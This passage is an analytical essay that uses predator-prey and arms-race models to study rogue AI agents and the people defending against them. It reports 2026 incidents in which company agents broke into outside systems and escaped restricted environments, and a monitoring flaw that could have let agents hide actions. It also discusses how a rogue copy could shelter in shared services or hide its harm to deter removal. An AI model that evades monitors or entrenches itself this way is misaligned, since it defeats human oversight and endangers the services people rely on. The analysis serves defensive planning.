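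Anderson and colleagues recommended spending less on precautions such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. A few gangs were behind many incidents, so arresting them would help people everywhere. But a country that pays for an investigation gets only a small part of the benefit, which is the problem Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg describe.

In a 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson and a partly different group of colleagues found much the same pattern. New kinds of computer crime cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year directly, and payment fraud cost tens of dollars. Defending against the botnets and other platforms behind both kinds of crime cost tens of dollars more. They again recommended more police work, and thought the authorities were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals. Their advice carries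 over only to rogue agents that depend on human accomplices.

### Does the cost of defence cap the losses?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people exaggerate the damage new weapons will do because they imagine the attackers adapting but not the defenders. He compares this to predictions that society would collapse as oil ran out. If the price of oil rises from $100 to $200, a plastics manufacturer that can use $150 of vegetable oil instead will switch. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any adequate defence that costs less than losing its carriers.

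On this view, defenders lose at most the cost of the cheapest adequate defence. If rogue agents threatened to cost cloud hosts $10 million a year, and better identity checks costing $2 million would keep them out, the hosts would lose $2 million. This limit also helps explain why defence spending tends to rise with the value under threat. When accurate rifles made it easier to kill a president from a distance, the Secret Service bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass.

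Tabarrok also points to history. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have not consumed a large share of the internet economy. War deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may have put valuable things online only once they could defend them, and deaths in war may depend mainly on how many losses a country will accept before it stops fighting.

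The cap holds only if an adequate defence exists and somebody has enough at stake to buy it. In the earlier example, the thousand victims stood to lose 100 in total, or 0.1 each. A defence costing 1 would be well worth buying for the group, but no single victim would buy it to save 0.1.

An effective defence also takes time to build. Suppose a rogue lineage does $1 million of damage in its first week, the weekly damage doubles each week, and the defence costs $20 million. If defenders need four weeks to build it, they lose $15 million in the meantime. If they need ten weeks, they lose just over $1 billion. Their total loss is capped at the cost of the defence plus the damage done while they prepare it, and with fast growth nearly all of the total can come from that damage. Buying the defence later does not undo irreversible damage.

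In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a group would be more capable than any yet seen, and he gave no calculation for the timing. If he is even roughly right, defenders would have to prepare before the first large loss, whereas Tabarrok's examples mostly involve defenders who can respond once they see the threat.

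Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, describe another way the cap could fail. They argue that if an AI system powerful enough to take over can win in one area that is sufficient for a takeover, such as hacking or biological weapons, strong defences elsewhere do not help. Defenders can therefore spend heavily and still lose if they neglect one area. Even if they defend ten such areas and each defence holds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%, assuming failures are independent.

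Otto and SammyDMartin add that defenders have to obey the law while a hostile AI does not. A security company has few legal options outside its clients' own servers, and police can act only after a crime and within their own territory. The law also helps defenders, who can raise money openly, hire people and work with the authorities. The article concludes that the balance is uncertain, which is reasonable given how little evidence we have about such powerful systems. Most rogue agents that defenders meet may be much less dangerous, and the cap should be a better guide for those.

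### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected a break-in. About a week later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. The agents were not rogue in the strict sense, but the companies' responses are the best available evidence of what makes defenders escalate.

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company was responding both to the intrusion and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

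OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its expanded monitoring increased the computing used by the monitored activity by an estimated 20%. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation was false, they were expected to pause that activity.

Anthropic followed at the end of August. Three break-ins by its models had led it to suspend outside testing of their hacking skills, and it had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by then. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed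 its safeguards.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better containment addresses the security problem but not the models' faults, so a purely defensive response would have been incomplete.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with internet access blocked.

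The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, The Straits Times reports. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Both companies thus escalated in steps. They stopped some work after an incident, added precautions, and then resumed with most of those precautions in place. We would expect this if stopping has a large fixed cost. Suppose a pause costs a company 10 and would halve its risk of an accident costing 1,000. Managers who put the risk at 1% expect a pause to save only 5, so they carry on. If an incident persuades them that the risk is 4%, they expect to save 20, so they pause. A company can therefore do nothing while the danger slowly increases and then do a great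 deal in a week. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as further problems emerge.

The companies were also reacting to the threat of greater damage in the future. Amodei described the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack as minimal, but he saw the attack as a warning about what more capable agents could do. Natural selection acts only on losses that have already happened, whereas defenders can learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster if managers believe the warning.

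Pressure to slow down also influenced the companies. Condon reports that it came from lawmakers and technology experts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* adds that more than 1,000 industry employees had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. The timing of the pauses is consistent with either this pressure or fear of future agents.

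### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model from November to at least January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier.

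Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. By then Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring.

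Unlike foxes, which cannot slow the evolution of rabbits, AI developers can slow the improvement of the models that future rogue agents might run on. But a developer that slows down alone affects only its own models, and rogue agents could still run on a rival's model or on one that anybody can download.

The companies therefore also have a shared-loss problem. Suppose one developer loses 10 by pausing, and the pause reduces the expected losses of each of five developers, including itself, by 3. The group benefits by 15, but the developer that pauses benefits by only 3, which is less than it loses. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Amodei considered even six weeks a substantial delay, because US companies are rarely more than a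 few months apart.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

Both companies still paused some work without such an agreement, which the simple model does not predict. One reason may be that a company whose agents break into someone else's systems has more to lose than its rivals, because it faces the investigation, possible lawsuits and bad publicity. In Baik's terms, it is the group member with the highest stake.

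Good safety practices can also benefit the companies that adopt them. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they help Anthropic recruit, and that other companies become interested in a practice once candidates cite it when turning down their job offers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks legal liability is vital but cannot make AI safe on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. A company cannot pay for a disaster larger than its own value, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent one.

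It is also hard to know how much the November delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company could check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products. It also says that Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors.

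Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. Funds tracking a set of global share indexes had to buy the stock that day, according to the blog post, so the rise is weaker evidence that investors did not expect the delay to be costly.

Cooperation is harder because such claims are difficult to check. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. If those evaluators could confirm a pause, rivals would have more reason to join it, since they would know they were not slowing down alone.

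## When the hunted side takes risks its pursuer will not match

Defenders who have the money and skill to finish a pursuit may still give up because finishing it would do too much damage. A predator faces a similar choice when its prey runs onto dangerous ground. Humphreys and Ruxton call this the dicey dinner dilemma, and offer it as another explanation for the many failed attacks that biologists have attributed to the life-dinner principle. The prey still has more to lose than the predator, but in this explanation the difference affects how each animal behaves during a single chase, and neither has to evolve faster than the other.

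### The dicey dinner model

A predator chases its prey to a fork, where one path is safe and the other is dangerous to both animals. The risky path might have loose rocks, a strong current or a second predator nearby. The prey chooses first. If it takes the safe path, the predator always follows, but if it takes the risky one, the predator can follow or give up. The fork can also represent a choice of behavior. For example, prey that run faster and risk a fall are taking the risky path if the predator must take the same risk to keep up.

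| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Value of the meal to the predator | 10 |
| Q | Expected harm to the predator from following onto the risky path | 6 |
| Ca | Chance that the risky path itself kills the prey | 0.1 |
| Cp | Chance that the predator catches the prey on the risky path, if it follows | 0.4 |
| Cs | Chance that the predator catches the prey on the safe path | 0.3 |

A predator that follows gets its meal whether it catches the prey or the prey dies in an accident. The prey survives only if it avoids both, which has a probability of (1 − Ca)(1 − Cp). The predator's chance of a meal is therefore Ca + Cp − CaCp, and it should follow only if

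B(Ca + Cp − CaCp) > Q

If the predator will not follow, the path itself is the prey's only danger. The prey should then take the risky path if

Ca < Cs

In the example, a predator that follows has a 46% chance of a meal worth 10, so it expects to gain 4.6. It also expects to lose 6 from injury, so it gives up. The prey could die either way, but taking the risk lowers its chance of death from 30% to 10%.

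If B rises above about 13, perhaps because the predator is hungrier, the result reverses. The predator would follow the prey onto the dangerous path, raising the prey's risk there to 46%, so the prey does better to stay on the safe path. The predator's expected gain from the chase is zero at a B of 12 and 4.2 at a B of 14. The predator gains by being willing to take the risk, and never has to take it if the prey can tell that it would. Prey would choose the dangerous path with a predator following them only if the safe path were even worse, with a Cs above 0.46.

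Humphreys and Ruxton did not test the model on real animals. They list as an open question whether prey that notice an attack do things that endanger both themselves and the predator, and they suggest checking whether predators give up more often where the footing is bad. It is hard to tell whether a predator that gives up was unwilling to continue or unable to.

There is also little evidence about how large Q is. *Dangerous prey and daring predators* (Mukherjee and Heithaus, 2013) found that hunting seems to injure some kinds of predator frequently, and that the injuries can be fatal. But researchers had rarely studied how much these injuries reduce survival and reproduction.

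McLean and colleagues argue that a predator should accept less risk in each chase than its prey does, because it takes part in more chases. Suppose there are ten rabbits per fox, each fox makes 100 attacks a year, and the risky path has a 1% chance of killing either animal. A rabbit that always takes that path has about a 10% chance of dying on it within a year, while a fox that always follows has a 63% chance.

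### Rogue agents inside shared services

Applying the model to rogue AI agents is an inference, since there are no known cases to check it against. In this application, B is the value of removing a copy of the agent, and Q is the damage the removal does to everyone else.

Suppose a copy runs on a rented server, where the host can close its account without harming anyone. It then moves into a system that schedules appointments for several hospitals. Defenders cannot isolate it there, so they would have to shut the whole system down for a day to remove it. If removing the copy is worth $100,000 and the shutdown would do $60,000 of damage, the numbers are in the same proportion as in the animal example. Ca is now the chance that the copy disappears without defenders acting, such as when a routine update wipes it.

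Defenders should be even less willing to follow than a predator is. A predator that gives up gets nothing if its prey later falls off a cliff, whereas defenders benefit if the copy disappears for any reason. A shutdown therefore helps them only when the copy would otherwise have survived, which happens 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4) with the same probabilities as before. That makes the shutdown worth $36,000, well below the damage it does. Removing the copy would have to be worth about $167,000 to justify the shutdown.

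The shutdown is even harder to justify when the agent has duplicates, and defenders may well leave the copy in the hospital system until last if many others are easier to delete. A shutdown makes more sense if it would also expose the rest of the lineage.

Shared services would protect a dangerous agent less than one that is only a nuisance. If defenders discovered that the copy was preparing to attack a power grid, they might value its removal at $10 million, and $60,000 of damage would no longer stop them. An agent that understood this would have a reason to do little harm or to hide the harm it was doing. Hiding it would protect the agent equally well if defenders were fooled, because they can act only on their estimate of B.

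The organisation that decides on a shutdown may also not be the one that benefits. Suppose the host would bear all $60,000 of the damage, through compensation and lost customers, but nine-tenths of the benefit would go to the agent's other victims. The host would then act only if removing the copy was worth more than $1.67 million in total. An official who can order shutdowns without paying for the damage may order too many.

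McLean and colleagues' point about repeated risks applies to defenders only if the damage compounds. If each shutdown does more good than harm, a host that faces 50 of them should carry out all 50. But customers who put up with one outage may leave after the fifth. A large cloud host that met rogue agents every week might then have to be much more cautious than a hospital that met one in ten years, just as a fox has to be more cautious than a rabbit. In the contest model, a defender with more at stake spends more, but extra spending helps here only if it reduces the damage or makes a shutdown more likely to work.

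### Drastic measures against a worldwide threat

Removing an agent that had spread around the world could cause enormous damage. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the research organisation RAND, assessed three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. He assumed the agent threatened a catastrophe, so B was already very high.

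The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would create a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside it to a tenth of its strength outside.

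The pulses might therefore destroy the power and communications that people need to fight the agent while leaving many of its computers intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer writes that officials would need to be sure "the cure was not worse than the disease", and doubts that the conditions for using this measure could all be met.

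Shutting down the internet might stop an agent from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. One way is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, because other computers store address records. A capable agent could also use the numerical addresses directly.

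Another way is to stop the largest network providers from directing traffic, but defenders would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States. Defenders could also cut physical connections. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

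Any of these shutdowns would interrupt banking, public safety and control of essential infrastructure. None would itself delete any copies of the agent, and people would have to organise the deletions without the internet. A drastic measure can therefore have a very high Q and a low Cp. If a shutdown had a one-in-ten chance of leading to the agent's removal, it would be justified only if removing the agent were worth more than ten times the damage.

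Vermeer's third measure is to release other AI software against the agent. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the agent needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the agent. This would probably do less damage than the other two measures, and Vermeer considers it more likely to work, although it is highly speculative. Defenders could run their software on whole data centres while the rogue agent had to rely on hijacked devices. However, the defenders' software might be too weak to win if they restricted it enough to control it, and with fewer restrictions it might become a second rogue agent.

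Vermeer chose measures with worldwide reach, so his findings indicate how high Q can go, not what removing a rogue agent would usually involve. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when defenders know where the agent is.

Defenders also have to know what is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. An official who thinks a rogue agent is a foreign government's weapon may overlook the danger of a shutdown and greatly overestimate the value of retaliating.

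### Making removal less damaging

Unlike a fox chasing a rabbit along a cliff, defenders can make the pursuit safer in advance by preparing less damaging ways to remove an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can stop a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. It also blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs.

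Suppose a tool of this kind lets defenders cut the copy off from the hospital system while the system keeps running, and this reduces the damage from $60,000 to $5,000. With the same probabilities, trying to remove the copy becomes worthwhile if its removal is worth about $14,000, instead of $167,000. The shared service then protects the copy no more than it would have protected a much more dangerous agent. MuleSoft says its order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but blocking credentials would do much less against a copy that had taken over the machine.

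Defenders could stop such a copy by controlling the hardware it runs on. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence, which defenders could withdraw from chips running a rogue agent. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need to be harder to get around, and that countries would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips include it. Withdrawing licences would not affect a rogue agent on old phones or TV boxes.

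Planning helps too. Vermeer argues that governments and companies that coordinate before a crisis could respond quickly at a local, regional or national level, and would have less need for a worldwide shutdown. A hospital with a tested backup could likewise disconnect its main system for a day with little harm to patients.

Defenders can also avoid the dilemma by acting before the copy reaches a shared service. The dicey dinner model applies only when the prey notices the attack in time to react. A copy has no time to react if a scanner deletes it within a second, but it might during a week-long investigation. Defenders who find a copy on an ordinary server should therefore avoid alerting it until they are ready to delete it.

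### Copies that do not try to survive

Prey in the model always choose the path with the lower risk of death, but a copy may not value its own survival. If its only goal is to finish a task, it might enter the hospital system to get data it needs, even if defenders are more likely to find it there. It might also pass up a safe hiding place that has nothing to do with the task.

Selection could still concentrate a lineage in places where defenders hesitate to act. Suppose a lineage starts evenly divided between ordinary servers, where 30% of copies disappear each round, and shared services, where 10% do. If both groups copy themselves equally fast, and new copies start in the same kind of place as the ones that made them, about 78% of the lineage will be in shared services after five rounds.

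## Whether the race ends in stalemate

Copies of a rogue agent that settle where defenders hesitate to act might survive for years without spreading further. Biologists use the term "Red Queen race" for a contest in which both sides keep adapting and neither gains a lasting advantage. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

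### Van Valen's law of constant extinction

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. He had found that the probability of extinction within a group of organisms stays roughly constant through time (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*). Suppose 10% of the genera in a group die out every million years. Of 1,000 genera, about 349 remain after ten million years and 122 after twenty million. Those 122 have had twenty million years to adapt, but 10% of them still die out in the next million.

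This was unexpected because natural selection should make a lineage better suited to its surroundings, and therefore safer. Van Valen argued that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are improving too. One species' gain is a loss for its competitors and enemies, so no species becomes safer on average.

Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues acknowledge in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that later researchers have questioned the fossil evidence. A constant risk of extinction could also arise without a race, for example if volcanic eruptions killed off old and young genera alike. Vermeij and Roopnarine doubt in *Reining in the Red Queen* (2013) that such races are common. In their simple evolutionary game with three species, all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

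Brockhurst and colleagues expect lasting races mainly where selection is about equally strong on both sides, as it is between most parasites and their hosts. Because of the life-dinner principle, they expect fewer such races between predators and prey, unless the prey are dangerous. On this view, a large difference in pressure between rogue agents and defenders would make an endless race less likely. But the pressures may not stay unequal. In McLean and colleagues' speed model, the capture probability often settled at a constant value because the side that fell behind came under more pressure.

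### Fluctuating, escalating and chasing races

Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three types of Red Queen race. In a fluctuating race, an attacker succeeds if it matches its victim, as a key matches a lock. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, so rare types do better and become common, and then the parasites adapt to them instead. Freshwater snails and their parasitic worms are an example. Rogue agents might enter a race like this if defenders always concentrated on the most popular cloud provider. Copies on other providers would thrive until their own provider became the most popular and defenders turned to it.

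In an escalating race, the side with more of some trait wins, so selection favours more of it on both sides. Camellia weevils bore into camellia fruit with their long snouts, and the fruit protects its seeds with a thick wall. The toxic newts and resistant snakes are in the same kind of race. For rogue agents and defenders, the trait might be computing power.

In a chasing race, victims evolve to differ from whatever their attackers are good at attacking, and the attackers evolve to follow them. The victims can change in many directions, so neither side simply needs more of one trait. Brockhurst and colleagues give the example of lodgepole pines, whose cones vary in shape from place to place, and crossbills, finches whose bills have to fit the cones. This type of race probably describes rogue agents best, since a copy could change its host, payment method or code.

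The same two species can also be in more than one type of race. Wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it appear to be escalating when researchers compare populations over a large area, but fluctuating when they follow one population for a short time.

### Steady success rates and rising costs

A stalemate in success rates can use up a lot of resources. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of trees competing for light. Each tree gains by growing taller than its neighbours, so they all grow taller. On average they get the same amount of sunlight as before, but they put far more resources into height.

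The same can happen in the contest model. If the stakes in the earlier example (1 for the agent and 4 for the defender) rise tenfold, both sides' efforts do too. The agent still wins 20% of the time, so the success rate alone would not show that the stakes and efforts had grown.

Costs can also rise much faster for one side. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest between a cyberattacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's investment makes its attacks stronger, and it also makes the defender's existing investment less effective, for example by finding ways to evade a particular detector. The probability that an attack succeeds is

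q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

where q₀ is the probability if neither side uses AI, h is the strength of the attacker's AI and d is the defender's investment. The effect of that investment depends on δ, which the attacker can reduce, and on s, which measures how good the defender's information is.

Suppose q₀ is 20% and the defender invests enough to make δds equal 3. Attacks then succeed about 6% of the time. If the attacker doubles h and halves δ, attacks succeed 17% of the time. To get back to 6%, the defender must invest 4.7 times its original amount.

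### A stable gap

A race can continue with a constant gap between the two sides if the side that falls behind responds more strongly and both can sustain the effort. Bono finds that the race he models settles at the same resting point wherever it starts, provided that only one exists. There is guaranteed to be only one if the attacker's AI reduces the defender's effectiveness no faster than a certain rate. Above that rate, there can be several resting points, and an early lead could then decide where the race settles.

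The race may settle at a low or high level of investment, depending on how much the attacker can weaken the defence. An attacker that can weaken it only a little gives up on AI once the defender has invested moderately. If the attacker can weaken it a lot, both sides keep investing heavily, which Bono calls a "costly steady state".

The number of places to defend also affects where the gap settles. In Bono's model, an attacker gains nothing from having more places to attack if what defenders learn in one place improves detection just as much in all the others. Without any sharing, a defender's effort can be spread too thinly to be useful. In the example above, dividing the original investment equally among ten places would let attacks succeed about 16% of the time in each, not much less than the 20% with no defence.

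Cloud hosts that share information about rogue copies could therefore stay in a much better position than hosts that work alone. Bono argues that defenders will share too little because others receive much of the benefit, although he does not derive this from his equations.

### The Conficker worm

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, led to a costly stalemate of this kind. Every day, each infected computer used the date to calculate 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The worm's owners needed to register only one of these addresses to send commands. Security researchers took the worm's code apart, calculated the same lists in advance and began registering the addresses first.

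In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to coordinate this work. The owners responded with a version that, from 1 April, calculated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. This probably took only a small code change, whereas the defenders had to get registries worldwide to block new addresses every day.

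The longer list also had a drawback for the owners. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so if the owners got one address past the defenders, they would reach about 1% of the computers that day. Even if they did this every day for a month, they would reach only about a quarter.

The defenders largely prevented the owners from using the addresses to control the worm, but the new version could also pass files directly between infected computers. In April the owners used this route to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. The working group's 2011 review listed keeping the owners from controlling the network as the group's greatest success, and failing to clean the infected computers as its greatest failure. Millions of computers were still infected. The owners had a huge network they could barely use, and the defenders had to keep blocking addresses for a worm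 that nobody seemed to be improving.

Conficker changed only when its owners rewrote it, so the race was between two groups of people making plans. Blocking addresses would be less effective against a rogue agent that could decide what to do next without outside instructions.

### Escape

One side escapes the race if it gets so far ahead that small improvements by the other make no difference, as some garter snakes have done. A rogue agent might do this by gaining control of hardware that no defender can reach. Defenders might do it if every cloud host adopted an identity check so hard to fool that an agent would gain nothing by getting slightly better at forging documents.

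Without a capable opponent, the side that is ahead may also stop developing. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained AI players in a simple game where an attacker sends units down a board towards a team of four defenders. He trained both sides for 500 games and averaged the results over 100 runs. When both sides learned, the attacker sent units down opposite sides of the board in 94% of games, and put a tough unit in front of a damaging one in 98%. When the attacker trained against defenders that moved at random and never learned, these figures were 14% and 21%.

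The attacker beat the random defenders in 14 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned, so it had little use for clever tactics and less time to show them. But short games cannot explain the whole difference, because defenders that trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps on average and still spread out to cover several threats in only 13% of games, compared with 93% when both sides learned. A rogue lineage that met only weak defenders might likewise survive easily without becoming very sophisticated, and then do badly against strong defenders.

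An escape may be only temporary if the other side can adapt in large steps. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, trained an attacking agent in a simulated network, then trained a defending agent against it, and kept retraining each in turn. Each could adapt to the other's improvements, but each had time to retrain before the other changed again. Oesch and colleagues warn that defenders may not keep up if AI agents learn to create new attacks within hours, minutes or even seconds.

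### Extinction

A race also ends if one side dies out. Brockhurst and colleagues describe several ways this can happen between parasites and hosts. The host can evolve a defence that eliminates the parasite, or the parasite can destroy its host and die out with it. A parasite can also die out if hosts become too scarce for it to spread.

Parasites that cannot move to new kinds of host therefore eventually die out. A rogue lineage that could run on only one model of TV box would likewise disappear when people threw the boxes away, but one that could run on many kinds of hardware would be much harder to eliminate.

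Defenders can wipe out a lineage without deleting every copy at once. A lineage shrinks whenever its copies die faster than they reproduce, and a small lineage can then die out by chance. If copies reproduce at a rate of 0.8 per copy per month and die of other causes at 0.5, defenders need to delete them at a rate above 0.3. They have to keep this up until the last copy is gone, even if the remaining copies are doing very little harm by then.

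### Cycling

A race can also cycle rather than escalate. In 2002, the biologists Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported an experiment in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolved alongside a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) for about 400 bacterial generations. They started separate populations from genetically identical bacteria and phages, and tested bacteria against phages from earlier and later stages of the race. The bacteria evolved resistance to a wider range of phages, and the phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria. The race therefore mostly escalated, although it took a different course in each population.

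In 2011, Alex Hall and colleagues reported that the escalation slowed as the race went on. Brockhurst and colleagues describe new types of bacteria and phage continuing to replace old ones while overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising. This was probably because resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness in other ways. As these reductions built up, bacteria became less able to respond to selection for still more resistance. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the race fluctuated from the beginning.

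Rogue agents could face similar trade-offs. A copy that encrypts its files, changes hosts every week and limits its network traffic has less time and money for anything else. Copies might drop a precaution once defenders stopped checking for what it hides, then need it again when the checks resumed. Defenders could prevent this cycle by continuing to run their old checks.

A software experiment supports this advice. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and improve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a virtual computer. From each of 96 human-written programs, they evolved a series of champions, each trained to defeat earlier ones. When each champion trained only against the previous one, many of them formed cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against all earlier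 champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

The champions also became better at beating human-written programs they had never faced, and champions from separate runs came to behave more alike. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. Each champion changed less than the one before, partly because of the experiment's design, in which old champions never adapt and each new one makes up a smaller share of the opposition.

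Programs evolved outside such an arms race were much more specialised. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Collectively, the evolved programs beat or tied with 283 of the 294, but on average each one beat or tied with only about 28%.

If rogue lineages evolved like the Core War champions, a long race against varied defences would produce agents that could cope with most of those defences. The champions' behaviour converged, but their code stayed as varied as ever. If the same were true of rogue lineages, searching for particular files would miss many of them, but looking for typical behaviour might catch several at once.

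### A model in which the attacker's advantage compounds

Two researchers at the Federal Reserve have proposed a model in which stalemate is unstable. In Nagaraj and Lee (2026), *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, attackers have an ability a, and defenders have an amount of prevention P, meaning how many ways of doing serious harm they have removed or made more difficult. These change over time as follows:

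da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa

Without prevention, the attackers' ability grows at a rate μ. The parameter θ measures how strongly prevention slows this growth. Ability also decays at a rate δ as old methods stop working. Defenders add prevention at a constant rate π, and attackers open up new ways of doing harm at a rate ξ for each unit of ability.

With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative numbers, the two sides are balanced when a is 0.6 and P is 1.61. If the attackers' ability rises slightly, they open new ways of doing harm faster than the defenders can close them. Prevention falls, so the attackers improve faster still. If their ability drops slightly, the reverse happens and they become steadily weaker. A small departure from the balance roughly doubles every four units of time, so the race almost always ends with one side far ahead.

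In McLean and colleagues' speed model, by contrast, predators catch up after falling behind. The models differ mainly in whether losing makes a side try harder. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, defenders add prevention at the same rate however badly they are doing, which does not fit the companies that paused training and moved engineers to security in 2026.

Suppose the defenders instead add k extra units of prevention for each unit of the attackers' ability. Prevention then changes at a rate of π + (k − ξ)a. If k is at least as large as ξ, prevention keeps rising and the attackers' ability eventually shrinks, whatever the starting point. The attackers' ability therefore keeps growing only if defenders respond too weakly, though in practice defenders could also respond too late.

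Nagaraj and Lee's argument about costs does not depend on this balance. Defenders who rely on detection must keep improving it as attackers improve. If detection costs c a year now, attackers' ability grows at a rate g, and people discount future costs at a higher rate r, the total cost in today's money is c/(r − g). With c at 0.5 and r at 10% a year, the total is 5 if attackers do not improve, 10 if they improve by 5% a year and 50 if they improve by 9%. A defender with a budget of 8 can keep up only if attackers improve by less than 3.75% a year.

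Removing a dangerous ability takes the same effort however fast attackers improve. For example, if an AI system cannot make irreversible payments, a more skilled attacker who takes control of it still cannot make them. Nagaraj and Lee point out that neither detection nor removal can replace the other, because in their model detection limits reversible harm and removal prevents irreversible harm. But defenders may be unable to remove an ability that everyone depends on, such as renting a server.

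### How long a stalemate can last

A stalemate can last for years and still end suddenly. Suppose a rogue lineage is holding its own, but each month there is a 1% chance that defenders find and delete every copy. The chance that it survives for five years is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so there is a 45% chance that defenders eliminate it. The result depends heavily on the monthly risk:

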